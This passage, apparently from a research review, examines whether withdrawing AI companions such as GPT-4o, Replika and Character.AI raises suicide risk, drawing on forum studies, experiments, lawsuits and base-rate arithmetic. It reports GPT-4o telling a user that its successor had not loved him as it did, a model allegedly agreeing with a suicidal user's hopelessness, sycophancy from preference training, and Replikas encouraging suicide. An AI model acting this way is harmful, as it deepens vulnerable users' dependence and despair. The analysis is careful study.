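Neither theory predicts suicide. Both address why grief is hard to resolve, not why someone would attempt suicide within days of a loss. Psychologists also developed both theories for human losses, within Western traditions.

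### Protest over GPT-4o and in China

When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, in August 2025, many users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* covers 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag, written from 381 accounts over nine days. Two coders found attachment to the model as a companion in about 27% of the posts, practical dependence on it in 13%, and both in 6%. These percentages can't be generalized to all ChatGPT users, because the posts come from a protest campaign and ten accounts wrote 28% of them. People who post in public may also exaggerate their grief or anger.

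Most of the Soulmate users in Banks's study had tried to take their companions elsewhere, but the GPT-4o protesters rarely wrote about doing this. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote of a companion. Huiqian Lai, who studied the protesters, argues that users who identify a companion with one company's model can't take it elsewhere, so all they can do is press the company to bring it back. Some protesters also regretted how suddenly the model was withdrawn. One, addressing a companion called Hugh, wished for "a chance to say goodbye".

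Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model drove the protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to demand rights or a say in the decision (28% against 15%). The figure was 52% among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced". Language of grief and betrayal showed no clear pattern like this. Loss of choice therefore seems to explain the demands better than it explains the grief, so giving users more say might reduce protests without easing their grief.

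According to *'I still miss him'*, an Associated Press report (Fu, 2026), some Chinese users responded to the closures of July 2026 by uploading their chat histories to other apps, hoping to bring back a partner. Others protested by uninstalling the apps or urging one another to call the authorities and the companies. Li Linlin, the 24-year-old who cried for days, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend. She compared the closure to parents forcing a couple apart, and said ByteDance's replacement app wasn't the same.

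The report's headline in Fortune refers to millions of bereft users, but the article gives no source for that number. Fu quotes two users by name, and the second, Song Wenxin, said she was not too attached to AI services. Sixth Tone likewise reported that "some users" felt an "emotional void", and the published accounts go no further than that.

### What a companion may have been preventing

If some people stay alive partly because of a companion, withdrawing it could be dangerous even if they barely grieve. The best-known evidence that some do comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Ninety percent of the whole sample were lonely, and these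 thirty were no lonelier than the rest, but they were more likely to report feelings of depression (23% against 6%).

The 3% figure (30 of 1,006 students) is hard to interpret. The paper's abstract says that Replika halted suicidal ideation, but the results section says that it stopped attempts, which are much rarer. The 30 students couldn't know what they would have done without the app. They raised the subject themselves, so others with the same experience may not have mentioned it. The survey also doesn't show how many of the 1,006 had ever been suicidal.

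The sample also favoured satisfied users. The researchers recruited by email from a list of Replika users and gave each participant a $20 gift card. Students who disliked the app had probably left within the first month, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* added that Replika's owner used the study in its promotion, and that forum users had posted screenshots of Replikas encouraging suicide. Maples and colleagues warn about selection bias and call for further research.

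Even if all 30 students were right, it isn't clear what they would lose in a shutdown. When they answered in late 2021, Replika contained scripts written by clinical psychologists and referred users to crisis lines if they typed certain keywords. Another service could replace those features fairly easily. Several students instead valued a companion that was always available and didn't judge them, and a helpline number would be a poor substitute for that.

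*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of chatbots and suicide risk, favours the second explanation. It suggests that chatbots may help mostly by easing loneliness and supporting users' emotions, and less by intervening in a crisis. It also cites a test in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. If companions help mostly through emotional support, the danger might peak some time after the shutdown, as loneliness returns or when a user next has a bad night.

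This doesn't mean that 3% of users would become suicidal if they lost a companion. Some of the 30 may have been long past their crisis. 404 Media also noted that the survey took place more than a year before Replika removed erotic roleplay, so it can't show how these students coped when their companions changed.

### Suicidal expression on the forums

Researchers reading a forum can't tell whether a user who stopped posting died, recovered, found another app or got bored. They also can't work out what share of all users are in crisis. A post that blames an update for a breakdown doesn't establish that the update caused it, since the writer may already have been getting worse.

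In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums around 19 disruptions, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. They used software to label each post for suicidal expression, among other things. They then compared the daily share of such posts with its earlier trend, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for wider changes in mood.

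After a typical disruption, the odds that a post contained suicidal expression rose by 11.5%. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%, so the data are compatible with no change. Do and colleagues report the increase as a finding because they used a rule that limits how often they get the direction of an effect wrong, and a result can meet that rule even if its interval includes zero.

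They also found that the odds of suicidal expression rose by 46% (interval 10% to 91%) after changes that removed or sharply restricted something the relationship depended on, such as access to the model or to romantic roleplay, relative to changes that left such things in place. A lack of advance notice made no detectable difference, though 19 events are too few to rule one out.

These results describe forums rather than individual members, so the share of suicidal posts can rise even if nobody has become more suicidal. This would happen if distressed people who had never posted arrived after a shutdown while casual users stayed away. The choice of events may also exaggerate the effect, because the researchers included a disruption only if users lost access completely or it provoked a documented backlash.

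The software was about 90% accurate in earlier tests, but suicidal posts are rare, so many of the posts it flags could be false alarms. If 10 posts in 1,000 were truly suicidal and the software were right 90% of the time about every kind of post, it would flag nine of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. Only about one flagged post in 12 would be truly suicidal. A steady rate of false alarms would largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. But the software was trained partly on posts from a forum for suicidal people, and users who lose a companion also write about death, killing and not being able to go on without someone. Some of the measured rise could therefore be grief that the software misclassified as suicidal thinking.

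## Measured distress before and after a change, and experiments

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found that posts on Replika users' forums became sharply more negative after the company removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. They also found that users expect to mourn their companion more than a favourite car or game character. The researchers ran experiments too, which, unlike forum posts, can show cause and effect. But participants only imagined a change to their companion, and the researchers didn't ask them about suicide.

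### What users expect to feel

De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine, one at a time, that seven things no longer existed: their companion, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. Users rated how much they would mourn each one and whether life would have less meaning without it. The companion's average rating was 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet, 55 for a game character and 47 for a brand.

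Some users might have agreed they would "mourn" when they only meant they would be annoyed, so the researchers also asked about disappointment and frustration. On those questions the companion scored no higher than a favourite app (both about 75), which suggests that the extra mourning is more than irritation at losing a good product.

A score of 64 doesn't measure the risk of suicide, or even of depression. These users still had their companion and were predicting how they would feel. They were probably more enthusiastic than most users, because Replika's chief executive helped post the survey on the company's official Reddit and Discord channels, and 49% of them described their Replika as a partner.

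In a separate survey, 101 users from Reddit rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more supportive than one with a close friend, but less so than one with a close relative. They felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands, which the researchers took as a hint that the group was more reclusive than average. That isolation could confound any study of their suicide risk.

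### Replika's forums before and after the change

To study the real event, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from January and February 2023, all from Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. They divided the posts at 3 February and used software to label each one positive, negative or neutral. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and their share of all posts stayed high for nearly a month.

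The rise in negative posts probably came from the February change, rather than from the time of year or the usual complaints after an update. The researchers found that the daily share of negative posts rose by an average of 11 percentage points after the change, but fell by one point around the same date in 2022 and by four points after a June 2023 update called Ask Replika.

The researchers then counted posts that matched a dictionary of mental-health phrases. Matches rose from 4 of 3,072 posts before the change (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 after (0.65%). They did not compare these counts with 2022 or with Ask Replika, so this result is less secure than the one about tone.

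In all, 67 posts matched, or about one in 190. If the change had made no difference, about 16 of the 67 would have come before it and 51 after, because there were more posts after. The actual counts were 4 and 63. According to a chi-square test, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

The forums became four times as busy after the change, so the share of matching posts matters as well as the count. At the old share, the later posts would have contained about 13 matches even if nobody felt any worse. They contained about 50 more than that. The share rose fivefold, but this ratio is very imprecise because there were only four matches before the change. The data are consistent with anything from roughly a doubling to a fourteenfold rise.

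However, the test assumes that posts are independent, and one distressed user might write five in an evening. If 26 of the 63 matches were repeat posts by people already counted, removing them would leave a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The dictionary is also a poor measure of suicide risk. It includes "I want to die", but also "PTSD" and "I feel alone". The total of 63 matches combines these terms, so it could include many suicidal posts or almost none.

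De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts about serious mental-health effects such as depression to see what the writers meant. Only 67 posts matched the dictionary, so the 100 must have come from a broader search. Of the 100, 34 explicitly mentioned a mental-health struggle. Of those 34 writers, 32 blamed the change in their Replika, and 24 blamed the feeling that they had lost it. Few of these writers, then, were describing an old problem unrelated to the update, though the update may have worsened problems they already had.

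Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, five times the number that matched the mental-health dictionary. A company that watched only for complaints could easily miss the smaller group of users in distress.

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbot relationships, describes a survey from the same series of studies, taken shortly after the change. Users who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. The researchers call this perception "identity discontinuity". The perception could have caused the distress, but users who were already low might also have been more likely to feel that their companion had changed.

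### The same comparison for ChatGPT

De Freitas and colleagues have since published a larger analysis that adds OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, as Boles (2026) reported in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues*. The analysis covers 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum.

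The Replika figure is a rise of 25 points, compared with 11 in the earlier analysis of the same event, probably because the researchers changed how they selected or classified posts. Both analyses found a rise, but the difference is a reason not to rely on the exact size of any single estimate from software that analyses forum posts.

Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health. These are percentages of posts, not users, and the terms counted as mentions ranged from "depressed" and "can't cope" to "suicide".

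Replika sells intimate relationships, while most people use ChatGPT for other things, so the reaction to GPT-5 was likely to be milder with or without advance notice. The comparison therefore can't show whether it helped that OpenAI had publicised the new model beforehand, while Replika gave no warning. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that, on both forums, people who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment partner showed more signs of poor mental health and more longing for the old version. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, found that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

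Posts on the ChatGPT forum about using ChatGPT for mental-health support or becoming attached to a model had also been increasing for more than a year. The rise began in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). A trend this gradual can't explain a jump within 60 days, but it suggests that the same withdrawal would have hurt fewer people in mid-2024 and that later withdrawals may provoke stronger reactions than past ones did.

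De Freitas told the Gazette he expects forum users to react more strongly than the average person. He suspects their extreme reactions come partly from individual differences, such as having fewer offline friends, and partly from how companies design the apps.

### Anxiety, stress and practical help

Do and colleagues studied 19 disruptions and found an uncertain rise in suicidal expression, but their results for milder outcomes were firmer. After a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. The intervals for both increases only just exclude zero.

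Stress then fell by about 0.4% a day compared with its earlier trend. At that rate the initial rise would take about 15 days to disappear, but the researchers followed the forums for only 14. They reported no comparable decline in suicidal expression. This doesn't show that suicidal expression lasts longer than stress, because they were unsure how much it had risen.

Companies that offered practical help seem to have caused less loneliness. Do and colleagues counted data export, continued access to an old model, refunds, farewell conversations and mental-health resources as help, but not an explanation or an apology. Where a company offered none of these, the initial rise in the odds of lonely posts was 49% larger (interval 7% to 108%). They found no clear difference in suicidal expression. Only eight of the 30 disruptions in their full list came with any such help, so they had few cases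 to study, and they couldn't separate the effect of refunds from that of farewell conversations.

The researchers also found no clear sign that disruptions aimed at vulnerable groups, such as Character.AI's limits for minors, produced a worse response. This is weak evidence that teenagers were not hit harder, because they measured whole forums, where adults who weren't affected could have written many of the posts.

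Another problem is that the study assigns each disruption a single date and doesn't separate the announcement from the closure. If that date is the day the service closed, the "before" period includes days when users already knew and were upset, so the measured rise in distress will be too small. This could hide harm in cases where a company gave notice.

### Chinese accounts before and after Doubao's closure

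In *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) collected 5,372 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo about ByteDance's removal of Doubao's personas. They distinguished the date the removal became public, 4 July 2026, from the date it took effect, 15 July. They followed the 114 accounts that posted both between those dates and in the 12 days afterwards.

The researchers labelled a post as relational if it mentioned topics such as companionship, a farewell, shared history or missing the persona. Accounts that posted more of this before the closure wrote more afterwards about saving records and rebuilding the persona. Each 10-percentage-point increase in an account's share of relational posts was associated with 51% higher odds of a later post about rebuilding, after adjusting for how often the account had already raised the subject. This fits the repeated repair attempts that Poonsiriwong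 and colleagues described, but only 45 of the 1,779 posts after the closure mentioned rebuilding, while 791 dealt with keeping or restoring the service.

The accounts that stopped posting may matter more for suicide risk. Of 692 accounts that posted between the announcement and the closure, 578 did not post about it again in those 12 days. Relational language appeared in 35% of their posts on average, compared with 26% for the accounts that continued. Most had posted only once, so many probably had little more to say. But the people who seemed most attached were somewhat more likely to stop posting, and Weibo posts can't show how they were coping.

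Ling and Zou did not measure suicidal language, and none of these forum studies recorded whether people called a crisis line or saw a clinician. Health services could count those calls and visits without relying on what people chose to post.

### Experiments with a companion that turns cold

Unlike the forum studies, an experiment can separate the effect of a change from the effects of other events at the same time, because the researchers decide at random who experiences the change. De Freitas and colleagues recruited users of various companion apps and asked them to imagine that the company had updated their app that day. The analysis included 320 participants.

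Half of the participants imagined that the companion now rejected their attempts to spend time together and had lost interest in deep interactions. The other half imagined that it behaved exactly as before. Some participants in each half also read that they could return to the original companion.

| What participants imagined | Mourning without the option to revert (0–100) | Mourning with the option to revert (0–100) |
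|---|---|---|
| The companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |
| Nothing about the companion changed | 8 | 16 |

Mourning rose by about 42 points when the companion turned cold, and the option to revert reduced that increase by 12 points. Most of the increase remained even when participants knew they could have the old companion back. The researchers concluded that companies would do better to avoid such changes in the first place.

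The researchers had planned to test whether the option consoled people who already felt that their companion was gone. The data suggested instead that the option made people less likely to feel that way in the first place. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs another test.

The option to restore the old version doubled mourning when nothing had changed, to a still low 16 out of 100, perhaps because it made participants suspect a hidden difference. A company could avoid the problem by offering the option only after changes that users are likely to notice.

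In a further experiment with 302 users, even an imagined improvement caused some mourning. Participants who imagined their companion had become better at understanding language scored 21 for mourning, compared with 14 for those who imagined no change. The score was 40 when the improved companion could also love hundreds of other users at once. An attached user may reasonably experience the retirement of an old model as a loss, even though companies usually present it as an upgrade.

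Participants in these experiments answered questions about mourning, how much they valued the product and whether the companion was still itself, but none about depression or suicidal thoughts. De Freitas and colleagues describe the experiments as causal evidence that changing an app can harm mental health. That claim goes further than their measurements, and mourning is a normal response to loss.

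The imagined events were milder than some real ones. Participants read on the same page that their companion had become cold and that they could revert the change, whereas Replika's users waited seven weeks for that option. Most participants thought of their companion as a friend, and 77% had no paid subscription, so they may have been less attached than the Replika users who protested in 2023. Participants were also answering a hypothetical question and did not have to cope without their companion afterward.

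Experiments can test the effects of ending real conversations with an AI. According to a summary by Do and colleagues, Kim and colleagues ended people's sessions with an immersive AI and found that warning them beforehand reduced their sense of loss. Longer trials are also feasible. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran longitudinal randomised trials with 3,532 people. A trial of that size could compare abrupt with gradual endings and, with clinicians on hand, measure suicidal thoughts. It would be too small to measure effects on suicide deaths, because at the general American rate about 0.04 suicides would be expected among 3,532 people in four weeks.

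### Did GPT-4o's successors lose empathy?

Many users protested that the models replacing GPT-4o were colder. If they were, GPT-4o users would have experienced something like the change in the experiment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested whether the newer models were colder by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini (a later reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini (the smallest model of the GPT-5 generation). A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to an AI. Each model went through each conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. Another AI model scored every reply from 1 to 10.

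| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. Crisis detection (recognising danger and responding suitably) improved, but advice safety (avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional matters to professionals) got worse.

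The models differed more in particular conversations than on average. When a scripted minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But in a conversation about panic attacks, advice safety fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini. These results support the rival hypothesis that retiring GPT-4o removed a danger, though the newer model also introduced a risk.

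Keeman and Keeman conclude that empathy did not change, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. The scores were already close to 9, leaving little room for one model to stand out. Style can also sway AI judges, and they cite work in which apologetic wording alone reversed many of a judge's verdicts on safety. They didn't test GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, the models that OpenAI had adjusted for warmth and offered to GPT-4o's users.

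A general empathy score also doesn't settle whether the users were wrong. The scripted speaker had no history with any of the models, so the test couldn't measure the loss of a familiar manner or a private joke. The experiment with improved companions suggests that a new model could be just as empathetic as GPT-4o and still feel like a stranger.

None of the 14 conversations involved someone grieving for a previous model. Researchers could easily add one in which a user tells the new model that its predecessor was the only thing keeping them alive. The replies would show whether the new model recognises the suicide risk or merely explains why it is better than its predecessor.

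## Deaths after lost access, and how many would occur by chance

In the two best-documented deaths that involve losing an AI companion, the user had regained access to it by the time he died. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had found the phone his parents had taken away. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old in Colorado, had been using GPT-4o again for 11 weeks. Public accounts of both deaths come from lawsuits, relatives and journalists, not court findings.

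### Sewell Setzer

Setzer started using Character.AI in April 2023 and fell in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let part of her case proceed. The order describes his last months in detail, but the account is Garcia's and the court has not tested it, because judges assume a plaintiff's allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

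In this account, Setzer became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist, who didn't know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. On 23 February his parents took away his phone, intending to keep it until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it, exchanged messages with the character and died shortly afterwards.

Some details suggest that the loss hurt him badly. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he couldn't go a day without the character and that when they were apart they both "get really depressed and go crazy". His mother also alleges that he tried to reach the app through her Kindle and her work computer during the five days.

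However, Setzer was also in trouble at school that week, which is why he lost the phone. He had told a teacher he wanted to be expelled. Losing a phone also cuts a teenager off from much besides a chatbot. He had apparently told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts before he lost the phone.

ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* describes a "cat-and-mouse dynamic" between Setzer and his mother, and says his parents had repeatedly taken his devices away before. He survived those earlier confiscations, which is weak evidence against a few days without the companion being enough to cause his death. But the confiscation before his death was meant to last about three months, and he may have experienced it differently.

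In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, Garcia blamed prolonged abuse by the chatbots and did not mention the phone. She said the platform had no way to protect her son or alert an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts. Her explanation is compatible with the withdrawal explanation, because five days of separation could have left him desperate, and the chatbot's replies could then have made things worse.

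Accounts differ on how he seemed during those days. KQED reported that he became despondent, and that after his death his mother interpreted his state as a mix of withdrawal and grief. In her lawsuit, though, she says he had seemed to be coping, watching television and spending time in his room as usual. If a watchful parent who had taken the phone herself saw nothing alarming, advice to watch for warning signs may not protect every teenager.

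### Austin Gordon

Gordon's mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026) describes her complaint and the chat transcripts in it. Gordon had come to treat GPT-4o as a close confidant and called it Juniper. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, he found the new model cold and stopped using ChatGPT for several days.

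By 12 August he had GPT-4o back and told it he felt he had "lost something". GPT-4o replied that it had "felt the break" too, and that the other version hadn't loved him as it did. A reply like this could make a later withdrawal harder for the user, because it encourages them to see any replacement as an impostor.

The complaint supports a link between Gordon's death and GPT-4o's return more than a link with its removal. He survived the five days without it, and his last conversation with ChatGPT was on 28 October, 11 weeks after the model came back, which is late for an acute effect of such a short loss. In those final weeks, he had a 289-page conversation with ChatGPT that dwelt on death and included only one referral to a crisis line. If Gray is right about what caused her son's death, he might have lived had OpenAI not brought GPT-4o back in August.

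There are also causes unrelated to the removal or the return. Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, interviewed Gordon's former partner, Megan Jones. Gordon had ended their relationship in 2025 and then told ChatGPT that he was still in love with her. He was in therapy and taking medication, according to Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide*. In late August he read about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents were suing OpenAI over his suicide, and worried that ChatGPT was talking to him the way it had talked to Raine.

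Gray wants the court to make OpenAI automatically end any conversation in which a user discusses suicide, and notify an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Ending the conversation would itself be a small, abrupt withdrawal when the user is in most danger. It would be safer if the emergency contact had already responded, but a person who confides only in a chatbot may not have given the company anyone to call.

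### Two crises without a withdrawal by anyone else

Joe Ceccanti tried to give up ChatGPT at the urging of his wife, Kate Fox. In Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, her lawyers allege that he had developed delusions while using GPT-4o, and that when he tried to stop, he had withdrawal symptoms and a breakdown in which he didn't recognise himself or his wife. Doctors committed him to hospital. After he came out, he had another crisis, and he died after a behavioural health centre released him within hours.

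This is the clearest allegation that stopping made someone acutely ill. But the effect of stopping is hard to separate from the illness, since Fox wanted her husband to stop because he was already behaving erratically. He also died just after leaving psychiatric care, which could have been dangerous regardless of his ChatGPT use. Even so, families and clinicians who help a delusional person stop using a chatbot should probably plan for the days that follow.

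*Suicide By Bot*, by Al-Sibai, reports that a man named Taylor, who also had delusions, wrote to ChatGPT shortly before he died that he couldn't live without "her". Taylor plainly felt a loss, but he still had access to ChatGPT, so access records alone would not have shown that he had lost a companion.

### An expert's remark and the search for later cases

Two weeks after Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, the Berkeley bioethicist Jodi Halpern told KQED that "at least some suicidal behavior has been associated with the abrupt loss". The article cites no study, and the only case it describes is Setzer's, so the quote is not evidence that researchers had compared people who lost a companion with people who didn't. The forum study by Do and colleagues, which found an uncertain rise in suicidal expression, came out the following year.

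Halpern may have known of other cases, but the only public evidence for her remark is one death with several possible causes. Her advice to parents to watch their children closely in the weeks after the ban was still reasonable, because it had little downside and the danger was plausible.

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a suicide caused by GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, Character.AI's ban or the Chinese closures of July 2026. Coverage of the retirement mostly described grief and protest. Four days after the retirement, Small (2026) reported that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to save the model and that one woman was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband.

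Such early coverage would miss most deaths. The public learned of Gordon's case when his mother sued, more than two months after he died, and Garcia sued about eight months after her son's death. Enough time has passed since GPT-4o's withdrawal in February for a family to have come forward, but the Chinese closures happened only five months ago.

### Lawsuits over continued use

Far more families blame a chatbot for what it did while it was available than for its withdrawal. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits blaming GPT-4o, four of them over suicides. Fortune (2025) reported that in one of the other three, a Canadian man, Alan Brooks, claims ChatGPT served him as a "resource tool" for more than two years, then changed without warning and drew him into delusions. If he is right, he was harmed by a change to a product he could still use, and a company that studied only people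 who complained of losing something would overlook him.

A later complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), concerns Alice Carrier, who told GPT-4o about her despair. Her family's lawyers allege that it agreed with her hopelessness hours before she died, and that OpenAI built the model to foster dependency and seem irreplaceable.

*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) lists Gray's suit among several that California courts considered consolidating, which would not be a ruling on who is right.

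GPT-4o's training may explain why it might both comfort people and endanger them. OpenAI showed users pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the ones they preferred, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. A model trained this way may learn to agree with people, even when they are hopeless or deluded. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. The users most attached to the model would suffer most from its removal, and may also have been the ones it put most at risk.

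The lawsuits have the same base-rate problem as the withdrawal cases. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at 14 per 100,000 a year, close to the American rate, about 9,200 would die in any 30 days. A dozen lawsuits, or even several dozen, can't show that ChatGPT raises the rate.

The cases involving continued use include transcripts, which can show that a model responded dangerously to someone in crisis, even if they can't show that the person would otherwise have lived. In the withdrawal cases, the evidence is mostly that the death followed the loss of access. Case by case, then, the evidence against continued use is stronger than the evidence against withdrawal.

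The evidence that using a companion leads to suicide would probably look stronger than the evidence about losing one, even if both were equally dangerous. A person who loses a companion and then dies leaves no chat transcript from the days in between. Lawyers can also sue more easily over a product's faulty design than over a company's decision to stop offering it. The number of lawsuits over each is therefore a poor guide to which danger is greater.

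It also leaves out families who never sue. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a journalist, Reiley, and her husband, Jonathan Rottenberg, decided against a lawsuit after their daughter's suicide. Their case is public only because Reiley wrote and spoke about it.

Newer models seem to have reduced the danger without removing it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, and the company's clinicians later found a larger reduction for self-harm and suicide. But OpenAI also said it still had to improve its safeguards in long conversations, which people attached to a chatbot are likely to have.

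### How many deaths chance would produce

If 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million users still chose GPT-4o before its retirement, 800,000 people lost it. At a rate of 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, 112 of them would die by suicide in a year, and about 9 in any 30 days, even if OpenAI had kept the model available. If losing the model doubled their risk for 30 days, about 9 more would die.

| Users who lose access | Assumed suicides per 100,000 a year | Deaths expected in an ordinary 30 days | Extra deaths if risk doubles for 30 days |
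|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| 800,000 | 70 | 46 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Both inputs are rough. The 0.1% is a daily share and the 800 million is a weekly count, so the number of people who used GPT-4o on a given day was probably lower, though the number who used it at some point in the month could have been higher. Many users also live in countries where the suicide rate differs from the American rate. The rate of 70 only illustrates how the numbers would change if these users were five times as likely to die by suicide as the average American.

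A single reported death after GPT-4o's retirement would be almost no evidence that the retirement was dangerous, because about nine people would have died that month anyway, and some of them would probably have been attached to the model. A journalist could find one such person, report the facts accurately and still mislead readers about the cause.

The absence of reports is no more informative. With nine suicides expected among the 800,000 users in those 30 days, the chance that none occurred is about 1 in 10,000. Some users almost certainly did die by suicide without anyone publicly connecting their deaths with GPT-4o, and twice the expected number might have gone unnoticed too.

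Even a perfect count of deaths might not show whether losing access raised the risk. In most ordinary months, about 4 to 16 deaths would occur by chance. If the risk had doubled, the count would still fall within that range about a third of the time.

The effect would be even harder to detect if only some users were vulnerable. Suppose 100,000 of the 800,000 users were strongly attached and only their risk doubled. The expected number of deaths in one month would rise from 9.2 to 10.4, which is too small a change to detect by counting deaths. To find it, researchers would have to know beforehand which users were attached.

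For a small app with 10,000 users, the chance of at least one suicide in an ordinary 30 days is about 11% at the lower rate. If closing the app doubled the risk, the chance would be about 21%. A death after the closure would justify an investigation, but it would be weak evidence that the closure was dangerous, because a death would be only about twice as likely if it were. The absence of a death would be even weaker evidence that the closure was safe, because no one would die after about 79% of such closures even if each one doubled the risk.

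The same arithmetic can be used to compare a sudden withdrawal with a delayed one. If suicide risk doubled for 30 days among 800,000 people, about nine more would die. Keeping the model for another year would cause about as many deaths if continued use raised its users' suicide risk by 8%. Over a three-month notice period, continued use would have to raise their risk by about 33% to cause as many. Three months' notice could therefore be worthwhile even for a model that does some harm, provided that the notice prevents the doubling. If notice prevented only half of the increase, it would be worthwhile only if continued use raised risk by less than about 16%.

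### What OpenAI's figures add

In October 2025, OpenAI released estimates of how many ChatGPT users have suicidal conversations and how many show heightened attachment. No other company has published large-scale figures on both. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts this at more than a million people, and the exact calculation gives 1.2 million. The share who show heightened attachment is the same, so it is also 1.2 million people.

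The overlap between these two groups matters a great deal for withdrawal. In a given week, about 1,800 people would be in both groups if attachment and suicidal conversation were unrelated, and 1.2 million if the groups were identical. OpenAI could work out the overlap from its own data. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) also gives OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania, 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people. Ceccanti's case suggests that these users also deserve attention when a model changes.

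The figures can't predict individual deaths. At a rate of 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 2,150 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each week. Even if everyone who died had shown explicit signs to ChatGPT, more than 500 other people would have shown the same signs for each person who died.

They would be more useful for watching a whole group. If GPT-4o's 800,000 users resembled other users, about 1,200 of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in an ordinary week. Chance would move that number by about 70 either way, so a 10% rise would probably stand out. OpenAI could have compared the weeks before the announcement, the weeks between the announcement and the retirement, and the weeks after the retirement, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

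Gordon's case shows a weakness in this method. He stopped using ChatGPT while GPT-4o was gone, so OpenAI's data could not have included any distress he felt in those days. If the most distressed users leave, the rate of suicidal conversations could fall while the risk of suicide rises. Users might also confide less in an unfamiliar model.

OpenAI also sometimes switches models during a crisis. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, it redirects sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. An attached user could therefore temporarily lose their familiar companion because they mentioned suicide. This may well be safer than leaving them with GPT-4o, but they might also learn not to mention suicide again. OpenAI could check whether redirected users keep talking and whether they bring up suicide again later.

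### What linked records could settle

Researchers could link a company's access records to hospital and death records, then count suicides and attempts among users who stopped using the service and those who stayed. Records from before the withdrawal would show how often each person had used the companion and whether they had talked about suicide.

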